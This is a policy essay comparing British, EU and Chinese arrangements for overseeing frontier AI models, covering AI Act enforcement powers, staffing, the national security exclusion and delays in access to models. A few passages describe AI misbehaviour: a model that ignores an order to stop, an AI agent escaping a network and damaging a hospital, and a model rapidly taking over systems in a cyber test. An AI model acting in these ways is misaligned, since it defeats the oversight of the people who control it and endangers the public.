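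Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme, focused on the highest-risk systems. Speed of repair will matter as much as the number of flaws found. He said that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is a large improvement, but Haigh advised fixing weaknesses within hours in December, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to take over the research systems in Zero Energy.

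### The argument over close ties

The best argument for close ties is that AISI needs them for some of its work. A chemist at a defence laboratory can tell whether a model's instructions for a weapon contain a mistake that would stop it working, and the NCSC knows which cyber defences a well-run company would have. AISI could hire a few such people, but it would struggle to match their organisations' experience and access to secret information.

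Close ties can also speed up warnings. Burnham had the Zero Energy findings before he spoke to MPs on 30 November, a day before AISI published them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, so organisations received the NCSC's advice after the model was on sale. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, which makes the delay less serious. The delay would matter more if someone found a quick way round those safeguards.

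When AISI works with security bodies, outsiders can check less of its work. So far this has not been much of a problem with cyber tests. AISI published a technical report on Zero Energy in which it disclosed its own mistake with the router. It could hardly be as open about a test in which a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who can see secret material, could examine such a test in private, but the public would have to trust the committee's judgement.

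Another objection is that a security institute will take a narrow view of harm. Kyle left bias to other teams in DSIT, and told MPs that AISI would not focus on freedom of speech either. There is a good case for this division, since people who test for bioweapons are not the obvious choice to test a recruitment tool. But it relied on DSIT, which Burnham has since abolished, so anyone with evidence that a frontier model discriminates now has to find out which department is responsible.

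The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of AI companies, objected to the military connection as soon as Kyle announced it. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued that the partnership with Dstl signalled a move towards using frontier AI in defence. She warned that such models have security flaws and that an adversary might extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that superficial testing by AISI would make these systems look ready for military use when they were not. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

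Kyle's letter describes Dstl helping to find out what models can do, not AISI approving them for soldiers, so it does not support the strongest version of this concern. But the government's interest in military AI has grown. In November 2026 two public funds invested in Agon, a British company building a virtual battlefield for training and testing defence AI, and Narayan welcomed the deal (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*). The investment does not show that AISI approves military systems. However, Narayan speaks for AISI in Parliament and also promotes defence AI, so he would have an awkward choice if AISI found that a system the government had backed was unsafe.

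Even if AISI ended its work with Dstl, it would have difficulty meeting Khlaaf's demand for distance from industry, because it would still rely on developers for early access to their models.

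## The EU model of a regulator with legal powers

AISI sees new models early because their developers agree to show them. A developer that sells a model in the EU has less choice. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. Most of this work falls to the AI Office. (Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves national security, defence and military uses outside the law.)

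### A part of the Commission

The European Commission set up the AI Office before the AI Act had become law. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office in DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy, and has it follow that department's annual management plan. DG CONNECT also supplied the Office's first officials. Kroet (2024) described the Office as a restructuring of an existing unit, led by Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997.

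The AI Act gives the powers over model providers to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the AI Office. In practice the Office's staff investigate a company, test its model and draft a decision, which the Commission then formally adopts. Unlike an independent EU agency, the Office has no legal personality or management board of its own. The responsible commissioner is Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president, who also answers the European Parliament's questions about the Office. Some reformers would prefer an independent agency, though the present arrangement at least makes clear whom to question.

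The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities, but it does not decide cases against model providers. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, and the Office can appoint panel members to carry out tests.

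National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on top of models. If a recruitment firm buys access to a model and builds a tool for sorting job applications, a national authority oversees the tool and the Commission oversees the model.

### Which models carry the extra duties

The Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Like the definition of frontier AI, this one covers different models as the technology improves.

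activeMind.legal's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. The model may have "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Both routes require somebody to judge what the model can do, so the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication).

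A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The six is there because a computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

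6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three and a half times the threshold. The model would cross it after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through its training.

Its developer would have to tell the Commission well before then. Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will do so. A company chooses the size of its model and its training data in advance, so it can do this calculation before training starts. The Commission should therefore learn about a powerful model months before anyone can test it.

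The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards the estimate. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, the same training data would give 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. The model might still be very capable, but the Commission would have to notice and designate it.

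The opposite mistake, presuming systemic risk where there is none, is easier to correct. A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The threshold is crude, but this is a sensible use of it because it settles which providers have to come forward and leaves the harder judgement for later, though the Commission still needs people who can make that judgement.

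### The provider's duties and the Code of Practice

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties only for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyber attack.

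The Commission's list of systemic risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It is broader than AISI's remit, which leaves out bias and freedom of speech. The Commission can therefore question the same company about both nerve agents and discrimination.

These duties also apply to foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, including by selling access over the internet, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. In the water utility case, where the developer had no office to visit, European officials would at least have a representative to contact.

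The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them followed a year later. Models already on the market when the duties took effect generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Some older models are therefore still outside enforcement as of December 2026. The later deadline matters less for frontier AI than for other products, because developers replace their best models every few months.

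The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what counts as a good safeguard against misuse. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. In its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to write down how they will assess systemic risks and what level of risk they consider acceptable. Providers therefore decide first how much risk is acceptable, though the Commission can challenge their decision.

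At the end of July 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Soares adds that "X", presumably Elon Musk's AI company xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta had not signed. (More than 180 organisations have signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

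Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must show in some other way that it meets them. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), it can also expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. Companies that sign can still face enforcement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act in July, confirms that the code has "limited legal effect" and does not create a presumption that signatories comply.

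### From a request for information to a recall

Articles 88 to 94 set out the Commission's powers over a model. Suppose the developer in the water utility case sells its model in the EU, and the university group there has just made its discovery. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the developer's duties as a model provider, so the group does not have to work out which of 27 countries is in charge.

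A university group with worrying results about a model still has to get the Office's attention. Under Article 89, companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and the Office has opened a channel for them. It also has a tool for whistleblowers who work with providers, and another for complaints about the AI systems it supervises. None of these quite fits the university group, so it would probably do best to contact a member of the scientific panel, which can alert the Office under Article 90.

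The Office would then probably talk to the developer. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page on its new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and plans to use formal powers where dialogue is not enough. At this stage the European approach looks a lot like the British one, but the two differ once the developer stops cooperating.

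Under Article 91 the Commission can require documents and information, such as the results of the developer's own safety tests. It sent requests for information in August 2026, soon after it gained the power. If the answers are insufficient, or the panel has sent an alert, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Office could therefore repeat the university's experiment without the developer's voluntary cooperation, although it would need someone with expertise in water treatment.

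If the evaluation confirms a serious risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the developer to meet its duties, add safeguards, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

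Article 94 gives the developer procedural rights borrowed from EU product law. The developer must normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, except in urgent cases. This is reasonable protection for a company whose main product is at stake. But together with the earlier steps, these rights mean a contested withdrawal would probably take weeks or months, during which attackers could use the model.

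The Act's word "request" is accurate, because the Commission cannot switch off a developer's servers or retrieve published weights. It can, however, fine a developer for ignoring a request, breaking the duties themselves, withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits fines to intentional or negligent breaches.

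The two limits meet where 3% of turnover equals €15 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, because 3% would be only €3 million. For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is 3% of turnover. That is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. A first fine could be far lower than the maximum.

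### Added powers over chatbots and other systems

Most people use frontier models through products such as chatbots, which the Act treats as AI systems. The Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of many such systems. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

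The Office now supervises an AI system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model it runs on. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both. The Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If another company uses one of these systems in its own business, a national authority still oversees that use.

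The first rule has several exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI systems in products that have their own EU safety laws, and systems used in critical infrastructure, the courts, law enforcement, border control and finance. In the water utility case, if the developer also sold a system that controlled the dosing pumps, a national authority would supervise that system while the Commission supervised the model. This puts each part under the people most likely to understand it, but somebody then has to pass warnings between the two regulators.

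The Omnibus includes a procedure meant to manage these boundaries. A national authority that suspects a breach by a system under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act. Within four months, the Office must either agree to use its powers or explain why it will not, a deadline much better suited to a labelling dispute than to an attack in progress.

The powers over AI systems are in some ways stronger than those over models. For systems, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The articles on models provide for neither inspections nor daily penalties, so an official could visit a developer's Dublin office to inspect its chatbot but would have to request documents about the model that runs it.

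This difference may matter little while the same companies make both. However, the Office cannot yet use its powers over systems to enforce the main rules for high-risk AI, which the Omnibus postponed to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, it can mainly enforce bans on certain harmful practices and the transparency rules.

### The case for legal powers

The EU model's strongest advantage is that a company cannot decline to take part. The Act sets out the company's duties, gives the Commission the right to check them and penalises refusal. It does not require the Commission's approval before release, so a developer can still release a model despite weaknesses that testers have found, as Anthropic reportedly did with Fable 5 and Mythos. But the Commission can now open a case the next day and ask the developer to withdraw the model.

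The EU model also benefits from having a single enforcer for frontier models. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, relies on 27 national authorities, and Christoph notes that critics have accused some of them of having too few resources and applying the law inconsistently. How a company is treated can then depend on where it chose to put its European headquarters. Under the frontier model rules, Anthropic and Mistral face the same regulator, and a developer can't escape the rules by withdrawing from one member state.

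Legal powers are also harder to remove than an institute without a statute. The Commission could reorganise the AI Office but would still hold the powers and duties in the Act. Removing them would require the European Parliament and the member states to change the law.

In Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), Virkkunen also makes a case for businesses, arguing that the Act gives innovators legal certainty. She warns that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale". Her claim about certainty is only partly convincing because, although the list of duties is clear, a company can't yet know how much testing the Commission will accept. The Act leaves that open, and following the code does not guarantee compliance.

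The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, offers some evidence about how these powers might work. Its main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, and it later opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that companies took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. If so, the AI Office could change developers' behaviour long before it fines anyone. However, the platform team had more staff than the AI Office and could draw on years of experience in competition cases.

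Political pressure could still make the Commission hesitate. Most of the companies it would fine are American. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened heavy retaliation. The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, so it has to deal with any retaliation for its fines. But it did announce the Google fine, which suggests that such threats don't always work.

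### Whether the Office has enough people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office gained its enforcement powers.

The Commission's own figures differ slightly from this. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff in six units, without a breakdown. That total is probably out of date, although the page mentions a political agreement from May 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen, answering a member of the European Parliament before the powers took effect, gave a total of more than 140. Over 40 of them were in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. On 30 July a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation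 and compliance. The small differences may reflect people joining and leaving. The figures suggest that about 40 people do the technical work on frontier models.

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. Supervision needs lawyers as well as engineers, so this figure is best compared with the combined staff of the safety and compliance units. They have 72 people, some of whom work on other parts of the Act. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, which would bring the two units to 110 if every new recruit joined one of them. That would still be at least 50 short of the recommendation, with about three years left to hire them.

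AISI has more than 100 technical staff and does no enforcement. The EU therefore has fewer specialists than the UK to examine many of the same models, and their evidence also has to hold up in court. If the Commission withdrew a model because of a flawed test, it could lose the case and find it harder to bring the next one.

The Office has been slow to fill some of its most important posts. Its AI safety unit had no head from the Office's launch in June 2024 until Matthieu Delescluse took the job in December 2025 (Bertuzzi 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Office still lacked a lead scientific adviser at that point, but by August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. It has also attracted good researchers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that two rounds of hiring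 brought in 27 technology specialists, and that the safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND.

The workload may be more manageable than the totals suggest, because few companies develop frontier models. If the 38 people in the safety unit divided their time equally among the eight companies that Soares names as signing or refusing the code, each company would get nearly five people's time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that for this reason the Office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. The scientific panel and outside experts can also help with evaluations, although Christoph warns that few people outside the companies are qualified to test these models.

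Five people could probably follow a company's reports and question its methods, but they would struggle to run their own biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests on each new release. A serious incident at one company could also take staff away from work on several others. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to influence how the rules are applied for years, so the Office has to make its early choices before most of the extra staff can arrive.

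The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. The 38 additional posts depend on the EU budget for 2027.

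## National security and the EU AI Act

The AI Office could not supervise an army or an intelligence service, even if it had all the staff it needs. The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty, and under Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". An ordinary EU law such as the AI Act cannot change that. Giving every risk from frontier AI a single European owner would therefore require a new treaty, which all 27 states would have to ratify.

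### What the exclusion covers

The third paragraph of Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies this division of powers. It protects the member states' powers over national security, including when a state gives the work to a private company. It also excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as people sell or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers systems abroad too, so an intelligence service in the EU can use the output of a system running in the United States without bringing that system under the Act.

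Recital 24 of the EU AI Act explains why the Act excludes military and national security uses of AI. The recital is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. It justifies the military exclusion on the grounds that public international law is a better place for rules on lethal force. For national security, it cites the Treaty on European Union and the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work.

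The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. Suppose a company builds a system to find vehicles in drone footage and sells it only to armies. The system is outside the Act. If an army lends it to a rescue service after a flood, the Act applies for as long as the loan lasts, and the rescue service must make sure the system complies. If the company instead sells the system to both armies and police forces from the start, the system is dual-use and the company must make sure it complies. When an army buys an ordinary civilian system, the army's use is outside the Act, but the seller still has its duties under the Act.

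The AI Act's national security exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, regardless of who carries it out. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) give the example of a private firm running facial recognition for an intelligence agency as an excluded use. The exclusion does not cover police work, even when it concerns threats to public security, or the work of EU agencies such as Europol.

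It is less clear how the exclusion applies to frontier models. Article 2(3) refers only to AI systems, whereas the duties on systemic risk fall on providers of models, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 97* calls for the two to be kept distinct. The exclusion for scientific research, also in Article 2, covers "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that the drafters left models out of Article 2(3) deliberately. Read literally, the Act would still impose a model provider's duties on a company whose only customers were defence ministries.

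The other reading relies on the general protection for national security in the same paragraph, which is not limited to systems. It would also be odd to exclude a targeting system from the Act and then let the Commission demand the source code of the model inside it. This reading seems more likely to prevail, at least for models that a government commissions for its own security services, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

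### How governments won the exclusion

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, excluded only military systems. Later that year Slovenia, which was chairing the Council (where member states' governments negotiate), proposed a justification for this exclusion based on international law, which remains almost word for word in recital 24. In March 2022 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law criticised the vague drafting, noting that the text treated "military" and "defence" as different things without explaining the difference (ECNL, 2022).

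The main fight was over national security. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained minutes of closed meetings for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. The minutes record that France's representative insisted on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence be kept "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. A source on the Parliament's side called the issue one of the toughest battles of the negotiations and said "we lost it". The French government did not respond to the journalists' request for comment.

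The governments had a reasonable case on military AI. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a French legal study, argues that countries should regulate autonomous weapons through international agreement, since a regional rule would bind only European armies. Critics worried mostly about surveillance. They feared governments would stretch "national security", which has no common definition across the member states, to cover protests and border control.

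Maggiore and colleagues warned that police with national security concerns could now freely watch climate demonstrations. Their warning goes further than the Commission's guidelines, published two weeks later, which keep police work subject to the Act. But the guidelines are not binding, and a government could try to relabel a police operation as national security. Campaigners are watching Hungary most closely because it used facial recognition against people at banned Pride events. According to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Hungary had not invoked the exemption to justify this. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told the journalists that the exemptions would have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect people's rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches AI ethics in Brussels, replied in effect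 that constitutional protection usually comes after people have already been harmed.

Neither side seems to have argued much about whether the exclusion would leave anyone in charge of a frontier model that both a bank and an intelligence service use.

### What the Court of Justice requires

Two judgments of 6 October 2020 limit what a government can achieve by invoking national security. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let ministers order phone and internet companies to pass bulk data about their customers' communications to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data. The governments argued that these laws concerned national security and were therefore outside the EU's authority.

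The Court disagreed, holding in *Privacy International* that a measure to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable" merely because of its purpose. A state acting entirely through its own agencies may be outside EU law, but once it gives orders to private companies in a field that EU law covers, it has to justify them. The Court accepted that a state facing a serious threat could order companies to keep data for a limited time, as long as a court could check the justification.

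The Court also described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. A threat to national security must be more serious and more specific than the constant risk of crime and disorder, which falls under public security. This distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can tell at release which kind of threat it will contribute to.

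Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 2(3) conflicts with these judgments. The Court limited the exception to purely governmental activity, whereas the Act extends it to private firms working for the state. Vogiatzoglou holds that the case law forms part of the EU's primary law, which overrides the Act, but she accepts that this is arguable. The counterargument is that the Court was interpreting an older privacy law, and legislators may give a new law a narrower scope.

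Whoever is right about contractors, the judgments make it very difficult for a government to shield a national AI champion by invoking national security. If the Commission opened a case against the company and the government replied that its army depends on the company's model, that reply would not end the case, because the model is on general sale and the exclusion does not cover it. The government could still refuse to discuss how the army uses the model.

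### Who is responsible in three cases

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model to businesses and also to an army, which uses it to plan supply routes and select targets. The AI Office supervises the developer, while the defence ministry is responsible for what the army does. The Office can ask how the developer tested the model for loss of control, but not how the army has connected the model to weapons.

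If military engineers discover that the model sometimes ignores an order to stop, the Act does not oblige them to tell the AI Office. The AI Office will find out if the army tells the developer and the developer has to report the fault as a serious incident, or if the government decides to pass the information on. This arrangement is unreliable because an army has good reasons to keep quiet about a fault in its own equipment.

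In the second case, a model exists only for one country's intelligence service. That country's government is fully responsible for it, including for deciding how much risk to accept. If the service trains the model itself, nobody has placed it on the market, so the Act's duties for model providers never begin. If a contractor trains it and sells it to the service, Article 2(3), read literally, would make the contractor answerable to the Commission as well, though the government would almost certainly object. The contractor would clearly come under the Act if it later offered the model to hospitals.

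The quality of control then depends on the country. Some parliaments have committees that can see secret material, while others have much weaker arrangements. Outsiders can't easily compare them because governments often don't publish the rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence and national security out of its survey, noting that a secret rule and no rule look the same in the public record. If an AI agent escaped from the service's network and damaged a hospital across the border, the AI Office would have no power over the service, and the two governments would have to resolve the matter between themselves.

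Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will find it profitable to build systems for security agencies alone. This is convincing for frontier models trained from scratch, which are extremely expensive, but less convincing for a version of an existing model with some safeguards removed, which a developer can produce cheaply.

The third case is a civilian model that turns out to be able to help someone carry out a biological attack. The national security exclusion does not cover this model, because the exclusion depends on why people sell or use a system, and the developer sells this one to the public. The AI Office is responsible for the model because biological incidents are among the systemic risks that the developer has to reduce, for example by restricting who can use it. The member states remain responsible for finding the attacker, protecting the public and treating the sick.

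The Office can require the developer to provide test results, but the people who know which groups are seeking pathogens, or whether a set of instructions would work, are mostly in national intelligence services and defence laboratories. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The Office might therefore have to decide whether to restrict a model without seeing the best evidence. AISI has similar difficulties with secrecy, but its partners at Dstl and the NCSC work for the same government.

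Some biological models may be outside the AI Office's authority. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a protein design model, and concludes that it seems to fall into a gap in the Act. The Act's wording is ambiguous about such specialised models, and the Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly. If the paper is right, the Office could act against a chatbot that explains how to modify a virus but not against a specialist tool that helps design the modification. Responsibility for the tool would fall to member states by default, even if they had not prepared for it.

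### INESIA and the uneven national response

France has prepared more visibly than most. On 31 January 2025 it launched INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. According to Indiplomacy, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works under the prime minister, leads the institute with the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. This puts INESIA close to the centre of government, much as AISI has been since July 2026.

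INESIA combines four existing organisations: the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the state's digital regulation experts at PEReN, and the national testing laboratory LNE. LNE (2025) claims to have carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years. With ANSSI's knowledge of how attackers get into networks, the members together have much of the expertise a security evaluation needs. The SGDSN's 2026 budget is €318 million according to the French Sénat, but this includes ANSSI, and most of the SGDSN's work is unrelated to AI.

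Military AI follows a different route. In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest", according to the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). The phrase closely matches the wording of Article 346, which suggests that France will guard its information about these systems carefully.

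If INESIA discovered that a commercial model was dangerous, France could not use the AI Act to order the developer to fix it, because only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for model providers. French officials would have to persuade the AI Office to act, perhaps without showing it everything they knew.

The French government called INESIA "une première en Europe" in its *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), which can only mean the EU, since Britain's institute is older. If the claim is right, Germany, the EU's largest member state, had no equivalent when INESIA opened. A German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains the Act's rules on general-purpose models to companies, but that is very different from finding out what a model would do for a spy or a terrorist. Some German agency may test models in secret. A small member state, with fewer specialists,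 would probably depend on what France or the AI Office chose to share.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The EU has its own cyber security agency, ENISA, which advises governments and EU institutions, runs exercises and helps national response teams exchange information. It is not an intelligence service and cannot order a developer to hand over a model, which became a problem in April 2026.

That month Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted it to selected organisations. They could use it to repair their systems before attackers had similar capabilities. Schaefer (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, that most of these organisations were American and that none were EU institutions. AISI had been one of the first testers outside the United States. Euro-area finance ministers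 and the European Central Bank pressed for access. According to The Next Web, they had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments relied on, while no European institution could see the findings.

Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, responded that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The threat was credible, but the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and a developer could argue that a model restricted to a few chosen partners was not on that market.

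OpenAI offered the EU its latest model, GPT-5.5, which was a good substitute for Mythos in some respects. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* cites AISI tests in which GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos passed 68.6%. But a model with a similar score would not necessarily find the same flaws, and the EU still had no list of the flaws Mythos had already found.

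Anthropic offered ENISA access after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU then had to set up secure arrangements for using the model. Anthropic was therefore not responsible for all of the delay that followed. The White House added to the delay by restricting foreign access to Mythos, though it later eased the limits.

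ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after the preview. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which suggests that the Commission had not used its new powers to get the model. OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA received within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had also received an earlier OpenAI cyber model.

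By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. AISI did not get it either, according to an anonymous source quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

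## The Chinese model of ministries sharing responsibility under the Party

No single body in China is responsible for frontier AI. As of December 2026, at least six ministries and regulators each do part of the work, and two Communist Party commissions rank above them. Chinese officials still have much easier access to the models used in their country, because Chinese companies make nearly all of them and must register a chatbot with the state before offering it to the public. ENISA, by contrast, waited five months to test an American company's model.

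### Six bodies and two commissions

| Body | Work on AI | Main hold over a developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, data and public-facing AI services | Can refuse to register a service, or suspend it |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy, telecoms, technical standards and testing institutes | Writes standards that companies have to meet to win customers |
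| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | National research programmes and research ethics | Controls research money and helps decide which technologies need an export licence |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning and security reviews of foreign investment | Can stop or reverse a foreign takeover |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and the protection of networks | Has police powers |
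| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Trade, including exports of technology | Registers exports, and can refuse a licence |

The CAC, which registers chatbots, has the strongest position of the six. It is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, so it prepares internet policy for the Party leadership.

A reform in March 2023 created the second commission, for science and technology. MOST handles its administrative work, which brought the ministry closer to the Party leadership, but the reform also took away many of MOST's responsibilities. Its work on high-tech industry and science parks went to MIIT, agricultural research went to the agriculture ministry, and the recruitment of foreign experts went to the human resources ministry. The national committee on research ethics moved under the new commission. MOST kept research planning and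 the big national projects, but it now has fewer benefits to grant companies or withhold from them.

Different bodies take part depending on the subject. Seven issued the 2023 rules on generative AI. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy on AI agents in May 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Sometimes two bodies handle the same case in turn. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent developer that had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that MOFCOM reviewed the deal and that a security review led by the NDRC then reversed it. The government reached a clear decision in that case even though more than one body was responsible.

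### One model from training to public release

A company in Shanghai that wants to train a large model and sell it as a chatbot does not need an AI licence to start training. It may need an ethics review under rules that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies issued in 2023. The company's own ethics committee carries out the first review, and outside experts must also check a few sensitive kinds of project, including systems that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems in settings where safety or health is at risk. A general-purpose model may fit neither description during training because nobody has yet decided what it will do.

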